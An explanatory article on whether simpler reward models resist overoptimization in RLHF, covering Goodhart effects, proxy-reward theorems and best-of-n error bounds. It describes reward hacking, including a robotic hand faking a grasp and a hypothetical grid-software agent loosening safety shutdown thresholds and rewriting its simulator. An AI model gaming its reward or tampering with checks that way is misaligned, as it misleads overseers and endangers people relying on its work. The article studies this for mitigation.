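# Do Simpler Reward Models Hold Up Better Under Optimization?

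## Learned rewards and what it means for one to be simple

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number scoring how good the response is. Language model developers use reward models because nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer or a fair summary, but most people can tell which of two answers they prefer. The reward model learns from many of these choices and then scores new responses in place of the people who made them. Developers then train a second model, the policy, to produce responses that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

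A learned reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgment, and a policy trained hard against it tends to exploit its errors. One possible remedy is to make the reward model simpler, because simpler models fit less of the noise in their training data. Another is to make it bigger, because a crude model of human judgment leaves more to exploit. Whether these remedies conflict depends on what "simpler" means, and researchers use the word in at least four senses.

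### Training on comparisons

The usual recipe starts from a language model that already follows instructions. Developers add a small linear layer that turns the model's final internal state into a single score, as Lambert (2025) explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Labelers see two responses to the same prompt and pick one. To connect picks with scores, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every response a positive strength and sets the chance that A beats B equal to A's share of their combined strength. Writing each strength as e raised to a score r gives

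P(A beats B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

and training adjusts the network to make the following loss small, on average, over all the labeled pairs:

loss = −log P(chosen response beats rejected response)

Suppose someone asks how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt. Response A recommends cold water and salt, response B recommends a hot wash, and the labeler picks A. A half-trained reward model scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.4. The difference of 0.8 gives a predicted probability of 0.69 that A wins, and a loss of 0.37. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.31 and the loss 1.17. In both cases, training raises A's score and lowers B's. The size of the gradient on each score equals the predicted probability that B wins, which is 0.31 with the original scores and 0.69 with the swapped ones.

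The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 5 to both changes nothing, so researchers set the zero point by convention. The loss also never reaches zero. It is 0.049 at a gap of 3 and 0.0025 at a gap of 6, so the network can always lower the loss on a pair it already ranks correctly by moving the scores further apart. Lambert notes that most reward models have no regularization beyond this loss. To limit overfitting, researchers usually go through the data only once.

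### Two ways to optimize

Best-of-n sampling draws n responses to a prompt from a fixed policy, scores each one and keeps the highest, so a larger n means more optimization. Reinforcement learning changes the policy over many rounds. In each round, the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, often proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting far from the starting policy. Reinforcement learning can therefore gradually reach responses that the starting policy would practically never produce, while best-of-n can only choose among those it would produce, even if rarely.

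The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the optimized policy has moved from the starting policy. Researchers sample responses from the optimized policy, compute the logarithm of how many times likelier each one has become, and average the results. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If every sampled response has become ten times likelier, the divergence is log 10, or about 2.3 nats.

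For best-of-n, the divergence follows from n alone. Rank all possible responses by proxy reward and let u, between 0 and 1, be a response's place in the ranking. A single random draw is equally likely to land anywhere, while the best of n draws has density n·u^(n−1), so that is the factor by which best-of-n makes a response at place u likelier. Its logarithm is log n + (n − 1) log u. Under best-of-n the average of log u is −1/n, which leaves

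KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula appears in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early project that trained language models to summarize Reddit posts. At n = 1,000 it gives 6.9 − 1.0, or about 5.9 nats. At n = 60,000 it gives 11.0 − 1.0, or about 10 nats, so taking sixty times as many samples adds about four nats.

Many later papers treated this expression as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a policy that answers 0 or 1 with equal probability, where 1 scores higher. Best-of-n can at most double the probability of answering 1, however large n is, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The derivation above fails here because it assumes that no two draws are the same. The error is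 at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability of the most likely response. That probability is normally tiny for a paragraph of free text, so the 5.9 nats figure holds there, but it doesn't hold for yes-or-no answers.

A nat of KL also corresponds to different amounts of optimization in best-of-n and PPO. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, labelers judged summaries from the two methods to be of similar quality at the same average reward, yet the PPO policy had a larger KL from its starting point. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) saw the same gap in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* and concluded that KL should not be used to compare optimization across methods. It works for comparing reward models under a single method, which is what most of the experiments on simplicity need.

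### Proxy and gold

The proxy reward is the score that the policy optimizes. Overoptimization occurs when further optimization raises the proxy reward while true quality stalls or falls. Researchers on the summarization project observed this when they optimized policies to varying degrees against an early version of their reward model and asked labelers to compare the results with reference summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries, but past a point labelers liked them less and less, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labelers' preferences.

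Lambert warns against calling this overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task, whereas an overoptimized policy earns more proxy reward even on new prompts, but that reward doesn't quite match the goal. Smaller models and penalties on large weights have long been effective against overfitting, but that doesn't mean they help when the target itself is flawed. Gao and colleagues, however, suggest that overfitting is a special case of the same problem, in which the proxy is the score on a finite sample. If so, these methods might also help somewhat with overoptimization.

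Settling such questions with human judges would take an enormous number of labels, because every point on every curve needs its own. Gao and colleagues instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, trained on human comparisons. They treated its score as the true reward and called it the gold reward. A policy wrote pairs of responses, and the gold model labeled 100,000 pairs, always marking the higher-scoring response as the winner. On these labels they trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against each proxy and measured the gold reward throughout, which required no new human labels. The gold model is usually much larger than the proxies. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that this gap imitates the real situation, in which human preferences are too complex for a network of finite size to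 capture.

The main limit of the design is that the gold model is not human judgment. It learned from labels, which have their own faults. A labeler may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, and Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball without actually grasping it. A proxy that copied the gold model perfectly would pass every test in this design and still reward such behavior. The gold and proxy models may also share errors, since both are language models with similar training, and the gold reward can't reveal those errors.

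*AlpacaFarm* (2023), a simulator for research on learning from feedback, showed how much the choice of judge matters. With human preferences, win rates rose and then fell as optimization went on. The same happened with a pool of 13 simulated annotators whose labels the researchers flipped at random a quarter of the time. But no overoptimization appeared with a single GPT-4 prompt as the judge, which agreed with people about as often as people agree with each other. The researchers suspect that human inconsistency is part of the cause, since noisy labels produce a worse reward model. It can't be the whole cause, because the gold labels of Gao and colleagues contained no random noise and their policies still overoptimized.

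Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, return to human ratings as the gold standard. They show that the change in quality under optimization depends on how good the proxy's highest-scoring responses are, which can differ between two proxies with the same average correlation with human ratings. However, their forecasts stop at 0.1 nats, and best-of-2 already reaches up to 0.19. At 6 or 10 nats, model judges remain the practical choice, and recent work such as *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) still relies on a learned gold reference.

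Overoptimization can fail gracefully or perversely. Suppose the gold reward starts at 0 and climbs to 1. If it then drifts down to 0.8 while the proxy reward doubles, the extra optimization was a waste, but the policy is still better than it was at the start. This failure is graceful because the gold reward levels off or falls slowly and stays above its starting value. If the gold reward instead drops to −0.5 while the proxy reward keeps rising, the failure is perverse, and the developer would have done better to leave the policy alone. How a run is classified depends partly on when the experimenter stops it. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) makes a similar distinction between a weak form, where over-optimizing is useless, and a strong form, where it does harm. The match is loose because the paper studies how the correlation between goal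 and measure behaves in the limit, not whether quality ends below its starting point.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms by which this happens.

- Regressional: selecting on a noisy measure also selects for the noise. If the proxy reward is the gold reward plus an independent error of the same variance, both normally distributed, a response that scores 4 points above average is on average only 2 points better.
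- Extremal: optimization pushes into regions where the old relation between measure and goal no longer holds. Longer answers are better among training responses of up to 300 words, and the policy writes 2,000.
- Causal: measure and goal go together without the measure producing the goal, so raising the measure directly achieves nothing. Informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer adds no information.
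- Adversarial: someone with a different goal games the measure. In a story from colonial India that may not be true, officials paid a bounty for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it.

Regressional error is the mildest of the four kinds. Under the normal model above, the gold reward keeps rising with the proxy reward, only more slowly, so regressional error alone can't produce perverse failure. Gao and colleagues attributed the downturns in their 2022 curves mainly to extremal error. They thought their models were too weak for adversarial behavior and cautioned that their results might not hold for models capable of it.

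Manheim and Garrabrant trace extremal failures in part to models that are too simple. For example, someone fits a low-degree polynomial because the higher-order terms are negligible in the available data, but selection then moves to the region where those terms are large. A reward model with too much freedom can fit the labelers' mistakes as well as their preferences, which adds noise for the policy to select on. Dropping terms that only fit noise can look the same on the training set as dropping terms that matter far from the data, but under optimization the first helps and the second hurts.

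### Four senses of "simple"

A reward model is most often called simple when it has few parameters. Parameters are easy to count, and their number is what experimenters vary when they refer to a reward model's size. But the count is a poor guide to the function the network ends up computing.

A reward model can also be simple in the sense of being smooth, so that a small change to the response, or to the network's internal representation of it, changes the score only slightly. Developers encourage this by penalizing large weights or large scores, which is why smooth and small-norm functions are discussed together in this literature. Smoothing protects against best-of-n only if it changes how responses are ranked. Halving every score, for example, makes the function flatter but leaves the ranking unchanged, so best-of-n selects the same responses.

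In a third sense, a reward is simple if it depends on few features. *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (2024) describes rewards built by hand from a few interpretable properties of a response. Rewards of this kind can do well or badly under optimization. Optimizing for a combination of the properties substantially raised the score from a strong reward model used as the gold standard, but optimizing for length alone made that score drop sharply.

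Finally, a reward can be simple in the sense that it carries little information about the true objective. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, treat every reward model as a lossy compression of what people want, one that gives the same score to behaviors people would tell apart, such as a valid proof and a fabricated argument. How much information a reward carries is distinct from how many features it has. Whether a program passes a thorough test suite is one feature, but it may cover nearly everything the developer cares about, while ten thousand features of style may carry almost no information about truth.

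A toy case shows that a reward model can be simple in one sense but not in another. Suppose a policy starts out writing 200-word answers, and true quality depends only on length, as 8x − x², with x in hundreds of words. Quality starts at 12, peaks at 16 for 400 words and falls to −20 at 1,000. One reward model gives 1 to any answer over 300 words and 0 to the rest. Another gives a score of x. Each has a single parameter, the threshold or the slope, and reads a single feature, length. Both are therefore simple by parameter count and feature count, but only the linear model is smooth, since one extra word at the threshold takes the step model's score from its minimum to its maximum.

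The smooth linear model does more damage than the step model. Against the step model, the policy gains no reward by going past 301 words, where quality is about 15. Against the linear model, it always gains reward by writing more, and at 1,000 words quality is 32 points below where it began. A step model can also cause perverse failure. With the threshold at 900 words, it would lead the policy to a quality of about −9. The outcome in this example depends on where the reward model is wrong and whether optimization pushes the policy there. A network with a billion parameters could compute any of these functions, and the policy would behave the same way.

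An ensemble, which combines the scores of several reward models into one, can be more complex in one sense and simpler in another. Five networks have five times the parameters of one, but their average is never rougher than the roughest member and is usually smoother than most of them. If one member scores an odd response 10 points too high and the other four score it correctly, the average is off by only 2. Averaging does not reduce an error that all five share, perhaps because they learned from the same labels. Consistent with this, the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) finds that ensembles reduce overoptimization without removing it.

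## Objectives that leave things out

The theoretical case against simple rewards is mostly that they leave things out, because they depend on few features or carry little information about what people want. Several theorems show that, under certain conditions, a policy optimized hard enough against such a reward ends up worse than it began. These theorems apply both to hand-written rewards and to rewards learned by networks of any size.

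### When the reward covers only part of what matters

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model the world as a list of attributes that a person cares about. The person's utility increases with every attribute, but resources are limited, so beyond some point one attribute can rise only if another falls. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The person gives an AI system a proxy reward that depends on only some of the attributes, and the system keeps changing the world to increase that reward.

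Suppose an answer has two attributes, detail (a) and accuracy (b). Utility is ln a + ln b, so each extra unit of either adds less than the one before. The policy can divide 10 units of effort between them, and it starts at a = 2 and b = 5, with 3 units unused. The reward depends only on a.

| Detail (a), which is also the proxy reward | Accuracy (b) | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 2.30 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
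| 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

At first the policy puts the unused effort into detail, and utility climbs to 3.22, the highest value the budget allows. After that, any further detail reduces accuracy. Utility drops below its starting value once b is under about 1.13, and it falls without limit as b approaches 0. The last gains in reward lower utility the most. Raising detail from 9.9 to 9.99 increases the proxy reward by less than 1% and lowers utility by 2.3.

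Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimization settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its floor. If one were above its floor, the system could take a little from it, spend that on a rewarded attribute and score higher, so the state wouldn't be final. This needn't be a disaster, since the floor may be tolerable. For unbounded loss, where utility eventually falls below any level one cares to name, they give two conditions:

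- For every level of utility, the feasible states at or above that level form a compact set. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns to every attribute, plus some technical requirements, are enough for this.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough.

When both conditions hold, the loss occurs for any continuous proxy that increases in the attributes it covers, and for any method that fully optimizes that proxy. The example satisfies both conditions if the attributes are measured as ln a and ln b, because ln b has no lower bound.

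The second condition matters a lot in practice, because the same omission can be harmless or harmful depending on how far the omitted attribute can fall. If something keeps b at 2 or above, such as a separate check that rejects inaccurate answers, the same reward leads to (8, 2) and a utility of 2.77, which is a graceful failure. If b can fall to 1, the policy ends at a utility of 2.20, slightly below where it started, and the failure is perverse.

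Choosing more carefully which attributes to reward doesn't necessarily help. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell simulate a content recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Its designers reward the first two, since well-being is very hard to measure. Utility rises, levels off and then falls below its starting value, and the same eventually happens with every other pair they could have rewarded.

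In the model, the system optimizes only the reward, but a language model starts with habits it learned before any reward was involved. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, allow for this by letting the policy act partly on the reward and partly on the true objective. If the policy weights the two equally in the example above, and the reward on detail is now ln a, it acts as if it were maximizing ln a + 0.5 ln b. It settles at about (6.67, 3.33), where utility is 3.10. Their general result is that an optimized agent under-invests in whatever the evaluation doesn't cover. This claim is much milder than unbounded loss and is familiar in economics from Holmström and Milgrom's 1991 work on employees who neglect the parts of a job that nobody measures. Wang and Huang expect the neglect to worsen as agents get more tools, because each interacting pair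 of tools adds a new way to do a task badly. Ten tools form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950, while evaluation budgets rarely grow that fast.

A reward can also cover every attribute and still be too simple. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) attribute this point to the philosopher Neth's 2026 review of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result. In the example, the reward 2 ln a + ln b gives detail twice the weight it should have, but its maximum is again at (6.67, 3.33), where utility is only 0.12 below the ideal. The reward 1.01a + b has almost the right weights, but it is linear. Because it leaves out diminishing returns, its maximum puts all 10 units into detail and none into accuracy, which sends utility to negative infinity.

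Cross and colleagues also show that a proxy that misjudges only one state can be catastrophic, meaning that full optimization leads to the worst state. The result applies to worlds with finitely many states, none of which people consider perfect. They illustrate it with a railway junction that has two switches and so four settings. The proxy matches people's judgments of three settings but gives the highest score to the fourth, in which the trains collide. With 20 switches there are over a million settings, and a proxy could be right about all but one of them and still cause the crash. The theorem shows that such a proxy could pass a test of average agreement, but not that training is likely to produce one.

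### What it takes for a proxy to be unhackable

A stricter requirement is that every increase in the proxy reward be safe, including those partway through optimization. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy hackable if some policy has a higher expected proxy reward than another but a lower expected true reward. Otherwise the proxy is unhackable, and raising the expected proxy reward never lowers the expected true reward.

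"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" illustrates two natural ways of simplifying a reward with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The first is to leave terms out. If each clean room is truly worth 1, a proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and bedroom but not the kitchen is unhackable. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms together. The second is to ignore fine distinctions. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 for each is still unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3, that proxy is hackable, because it ranks the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen (2 against 1) when their true value is lower (2.5 against 3). As a rule of thumb, leaving details out is safe only if all of them together matter no more than any single detail that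 remains.

Even the safe cases are safe only if the robot's choices are all-or-nothing. Suppose the robot has the proxy that ignores only the kitchen, and it flips a coin to decide whether to clean the attic. Its expected proxy reward and expected true reward are both 0.5. A policy that always cleans only the kitchen has a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 1. The two rewards rank these policies in opposite orders, so the proxy is hackable. Language models' policies are usually random too, because they sample their responses.

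Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all randomized policies, the only unhackable proxies are constant ones, which give no training signal, and ones that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does. The argument is easiest to follow for policies that can pick a plan at random and stick to it. Mixing the best and worst policies in every proportion gives a scale running from worst to best. Any other policy matches one mixture on the scale in proxy reward and one in true reward. If those two mixtures differ, a mixture between them scores higher than the policy on one reward and lower on the other, which makes the proxy hackable. If they are the same for every policy, the two rewards rank all policies identically. The theorem still applies when only policies close to the proxy's optimum are considered.

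With a finite list of policies, an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward does exist. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) makes a small correction to this theorem, showing that it fails in the degenerate case where the policies' average visits to states and actions all lie on one line. Neither version is very reassuring for language models, because their training can adjust probabilities continuously.

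Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict. A proxy counts as hackable even if its only disagreement with the true reward involves a policy that optimization would never find. Their example is a robot learning to wash dishes, which is very unlikely to solve climate change on the way. Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a looser definition in 2024, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. It covers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under a reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximizes it has a lower true reward than the reference policy. This is close to perverse failure, and it is the better standard for judging reward models, because nearly every learned reward model, simple or complex, fails the strict definition.

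### Counting the bits in an objective

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) counts bits of information, whereas earlier work counted attributes. In its model, a designer builds a proxy reward over outcomes, and a very capable agent that knows its environment picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The paper measures the proxy's content by its mutual information with the true reward, which is the number of bits that knowing one reveals about the other. If the designer's whole message to the agent is k bits long, the proxy can't share more than k bits with the true reward. A labeler's choice between two given responses carries at most one bit, so 100,000 such choices carry at most 100,000 bits.

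They define catastrophe using two reference points. One is a policy that knows nothing about the environment or the true reward. A robot controlled by an untrained network, for example, would fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The other is a highly capable agent that maximizes a reward unrelated to human preferences, which could rearrange the world in ways nobody wants. A safety threshold lies between the two, and performance below it counts as catastrophic. In a follow-up, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) avoid the more common comparison with optimal performance because an agent can fall well short of the optimum and still do good. They also separate catastrophe from ordinary harm, such as a robot knocking over a vase, which is worse than not deploying the robot but isn't catastrophic.

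The bound in their first paper uses three quantities. V is the safety threshold. B is the baseline set by the agent with the unrelated reward (the mean of its true reward plus half the standard deviation). Attainability, p, is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face and taken for the most attainable outcome. If the agent's expected true reward is at least V, then

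bits shared ≥ (1/p) × [V log₂(V/B) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − B))]

The bracket is the KL divergence between two biased coins that land heads with probabilities V and B. With V = 0.5 and B = 0.01, it is 2.82 − 0.49, or 2.33 bits. If attainability is one in a million, the designer has to supply at least 2.3 million bits.

The multiplication arises, for example, when a chatbot will face one of a million equally likely prompts. An outcome consists of a prompt and a response. The chatbot can choose any response but can't choose the prompt, so each outcome has an attainability of one in a million. The designer doesn't know which prompt will arrive, so for prompts in general, the response the proxy scores highest has to be good. That takes about 2.33 bits per prompt, and the bits add up across prompts if nothing learned about one prompt helps with another.

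Lowering B from 0.01 to one in a million raises the bracket only from 2.33 to about 9 bits, but making outcomes a thousand times less attainable multiplies the bound by a thousand. Even 2.3 million bits is about 290 kilobytes, so the bound becomes prohibitive only when the numbers are large. Marklund and colleagues consider much larger numbers in their example of a coding agent that maintains an energy grid's software, where one outcome is a full record of future requests, data and logs. They suggest that specifying one safe outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer would need millions or billions of such outcomes because any particular one will probably turn out to be unattainable. If the reward instead counts outages and passed simulation tests, the agent could raise its reward by loosening the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns and by rewriting the simulator.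 Both changes make a serious blackout more likely.

### Goldilocks' Law

The bound applies to an agent that optimizes fully. Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result about limited optimization, which they call Goldilocks' Law. The agent starts from an even mixture of the best uninformed policies, then maximizes λ times the expected proxy reward, minus the KL divergence from that mixture. A larger λ lets the agent optimize harder and move further from the mixture. For any positive number of bits, however small, there is a proxy containing no more than that many bits and a value of λ for which the agent does better than every uninformed policy. The only condition is that policies that look equally good in advance sometimes differ in actual value.

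When λ is small, the true reward changes by roughly λ times its covariance with the proxy across the starting policies. Any proxy with a positive covariance therefore helps at first, even if optimizing it fully would be disastrous. Rewarding detail alone likewise improves the answer until a reaches 5.

Goldilocks' Law guarantees only that some suitable proxy and some suitable λ exist. It doesn't provide a way to find them, and the improvement could be tiny. Still, it means that the case against simple objectives depends on the amount of optimization, since a crude reward can be useful to a developer who stops early enough.

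### Objectives that change, and values that generalize

The unbounded-loss theorem and the bits bound both assume that the designer fixes the objective in advance. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that utility is guaranteed to improve if the designer instead always rewards the attributes with the highest sensitivity and updates the reward before the world has changed much. They define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained by spending a little more of the shared resource on it. At (2, 5), that is 1/2 for detail and 1/5 for accuracy, so the designer should reward detail. At (5, 5) the two are equal, so the system should stop there. Another solution is to prevent the system from changing the omitted attributes. With b fixed at 5, the policy in the example stops at the best possible point.

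The guarantee for updated rewards holds only if the system doesn't waste resources or interfere with the updates. If the system might destroy a lot of accuracy for slightly more detail, the safest choice is to switch it off immediately. In practice, developers can update a language model's reward by collecting new comparisons of the current policy's responses and retraining the reward model. Marklund and colleagues also suggest updating the objective as the agent acts, and letting the agent ask about outcomes it is unsure of.

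The most questionable assumption in the bits bound is that rewards are independent across outcomes. Under this assumption, knowing that one answer is good doesn't help predict the reward of any other answer, even a paraphrase. But developers train reward models because judgments about some responses carry over to others. Marklund and colleagues recognize this limitation and prove a second version of the theorem that groups outcomes into cells, with identical rewards within each cell and independent rewards across cells. The formula stays the same, except that p is now the chance that the agent can reach a given cell.

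They argue that this changes little, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable together. If one outcome in a cell is out of reach, so are the others, and the cell is no more attainable than a single outcome. The bound depends heavily on this assumption. Suppose instead that a cell contains a million outcomes, each attainable with a chance of one in a million, independently of the rest. The agent can then reach at least one of them 63% of the time, and the bound falls from 2.3 million bits to 3.7 bits. Reality is presumably somewhere in between, and the theorem doesn't determine where.

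The strongest reply to this line of argument is that human values are less complicated than they look. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, De Font-Reaulx (2025) observes that he has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, yet he is confident that this person doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom. He can infer this from more basic values such as health. In his account, an outcome's value is its intrinsic value plus the difference it makes to other things the person cares about. Someone who gets a flu shot probably wants to avoid the flu, and so probably wants to avoid other illnesses too. The same reasoning covers disasters that have never happened, because they would destroy things we know people value.

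If he is right, the independence assumption fails. A proxy can't share more bits with the true reward than the true reward contains. If a modest number of basic values generates all the others, the true reward may contain few bits, and a compact objective could capture most of them. Simplicity would then help, provided it matched the structure of what people want.

De Font-Reaulx doesn't claim that current methods achieve this. He criticizes standard ways of learning rewards from behavior because they record that a person values a vaccination but not why, and without the reason, the person's other values can't be inferred. A reward model trained on comparisons has a similar problem, since the labels contain only the choices. But it starts from a language model trained on a lot of text about scorpions and vaccines, which may supply some of the missing structure.

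Grace (2022) makes a related reply in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*. *Cruxes in Katja Grace's Counterarguments* summarizes her as arguing that AI systems learn what human faces look like without leaving out noses, so they may learn human values without leaving out essential parts. Critics answer that producing a typical face is different from searching for the image that scores highest on a measure of how face-like it is. Similarly, de Font-Reaulx and Grace make it plausible that reward models generalize well to typical responses, but that doesn't guarantee accurate scores for the unusual responses that a policy finds by optimizing.

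### The Proxy Compression Hypothesis

Wang and colleagues view reward models as lossy compression. Under their Proxy Compression Hypothesis, reward hacking results from three forces acting together. Compression discards distinctions that people care about. Optimization then pushes the policy toward responses where those distinctions matter, because high scores are easier to earn there. As developers adjust the policy and the evaluator in response to each other, the two can also end up with the same blind spots. The hypothesis would explain long or flattering answers as well as more elaborate hacks.

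The compression explanation is still a hypothesis. Wang and colleagues define compression as a general mapping from features to scores, but they do not quantify how much it discards. Almost any failure can count as evidence for the hypothesis after the fact, because it is always possible to find some distinction that was lost.

Compression also does not necessarily lead to hacking. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, notes that a single score can rank responses perfectly for a particular task, however rich the considerations behind the ranking. If the proxy equals the true reward plus a constant, every score is wrong, but best-of-n still picks the right response. The cleaning robot's proxy that ignored the kitchen was also safe as long as the robot didn't randomize. Discarded information matters only if it would have changed the ranking among the responses that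 the policy can reach.

When a reward leaves out information, optimizing it can also achieve nothing useful without making anything worse. Wahi describes an automated process that revised a system's instructions to raise its scores from an AI judge. After one revision copied the judge's preferred vocabulary, the share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision at identifying defects stayed the same. To test whether losing information predicts when optimization does harm, researchers would need to vary how much information a reward carries about the true objective while keeping the optimizer fixed.

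## The shape of the errors and limits on the optimizer

Two reward models with the same average error can fail in very different ways. Suppose the true quality of a policy's responses is spread evenly from 0 to 1. The first reward model's scores are each 0.01 too high or too low at random. The second scores every response correctly except one in 10,000, which has a true quality of 0 but gets a score just above 1. Both have a root-mean-square error of 0.01. On randomly drawn pairs, the first model picks the better response about 99% of the time and the second 99.98% of the time, so the second looks better on a test.

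Under best-of-n, the evenly wrong model always selects a response within 0.02 of the best one in the sample. The rarely wrong model does well at first and then fails completely:

| n | Chance that the sample contains an overrated response | Average true quality of the selected response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.91 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 0.90 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 0.37 |
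| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 0.00 |

The failure becomes perverse at about 7,000 samples, although the proxy reward never stops rising.

### Why a low test error guarantees little

Optimization changes which errors count. The gap between a policy's average proxy reward and its average true reward is the average error, with each response weighted by how much likelier the policy has made it. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound this gap:

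gap ≤ √(1 + χ²) × root-mean-square error on the training distribution

The χ² divergence, like KL, measures how far the policy has moved. The quantity 1 + χ² is the average, over the starting policy's responses, of the squared ratio of each response's new probability to its old one. For best-of-n it equals n²/(2n − 1), or roughly n/2, so the multiplier, its square root, is about 7 at n = 100 and 71 at n = 10,000. With an error of 0.01, the bound on the gap is 0.07 and 0.71, respectively. The rarely wrong model comes close to the bound, with a gap of 0.63 at n = 10,000, while the evenly wrong model's gap never exceeds 0.01. A test on ordinary responses measures the error but not the multiplier, which depends on the optimizer.

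A better way of choosing among the samples can't remove the problem in general. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) defines regret as how far the selected response falls short, in true reward, of what a better target policy would produce. It proves that for any selection method, there are cases where regret is at least a quarter of the reward model's root-mean-square error times the square root of the coverage coefficient. This coefficient measures how much more likely the target policy's responses are under that policy than under the starting policy. If the target policy draws evenly from the best 1 in 10,000 responses, the coefficient is 10,000, and an error of 0.01 can lead to a regret of at least 0.25.

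Choosing n well helps a lot, however. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, measure a reward model's error by how often it misjudges pairs of typical responses. If that error is small, best-of-n with a well-chosen n achieves an optimal win rate, but too large an n still leads to reward hacking. The rarely wrong model is excellent at n = 100, but a developer who sees only the proxy reward can't tell that they should stop there.

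Real reward models also make more errors on the kinds of responses the policy ends up producing. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, sorted the responses from a training run by whether they contained any token that the reward model's training data would not support in that position. The proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of comparisons when the responses were supported, but on only 58.1% when they weren't. Unsupported responses became more common as training went on. One remedy is to label the kinds of responses the policy is starting to produce. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) bounds regret in terms of the error on the labeled responses and a coverage factor, which can be arbitrarily large even when all rewards are bounded. The paper therefore chooses which responses to label to keep that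 factor small.

### Normally distributed errors

Suppose the proxy reward is the true reward X plus independent noise Z, with both normally distributed around 0. If a response has a proxy reward of s and a true reward of x, its noise must be s − x. The density of that combination is proportional to

exp(−x²/2Var(X) − (s − x)²/2Var(Z))

which is largest where x/Var(X) = (s − x)/Var(Z). Given s, the true reward is itself normally distributed, so this peak is also its average:

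average true reward = s × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

Gao and colleagues use this formula to describe regressional error. When the true reward and the noise have equal variance, the slope is 1/2, so true reward rises by half as much as proxy reward. If the noise has three times the variance of the true reward, it rises by a quarter as much. The highest of 1,000 normal draws lies 3.24 standard deviations above the mean on average, so when both variances are 1, best-of-1,000 selects a response with a proxy reward of about 4.58 and a true reward of about 2.29. With a perfect reward model, the selected response would have a true reward of 3.24, but even with the noisy one, true reward keeps rising as proxy reward does.

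The noise doesn't have to be independent for this to hold. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) allows a covariance c between true reward and error. If their variances are a and b, the slope becomes (a + c)/(a + b + 2c). This is negative only if a + c is negative, but then the proxy would also be negatively correlated with the true reward among ordinary responses, which any reasonable test would catch. Jointly normal errors therefore can't produce the rise and then fall in gold reward that Gao and colleagues observed.

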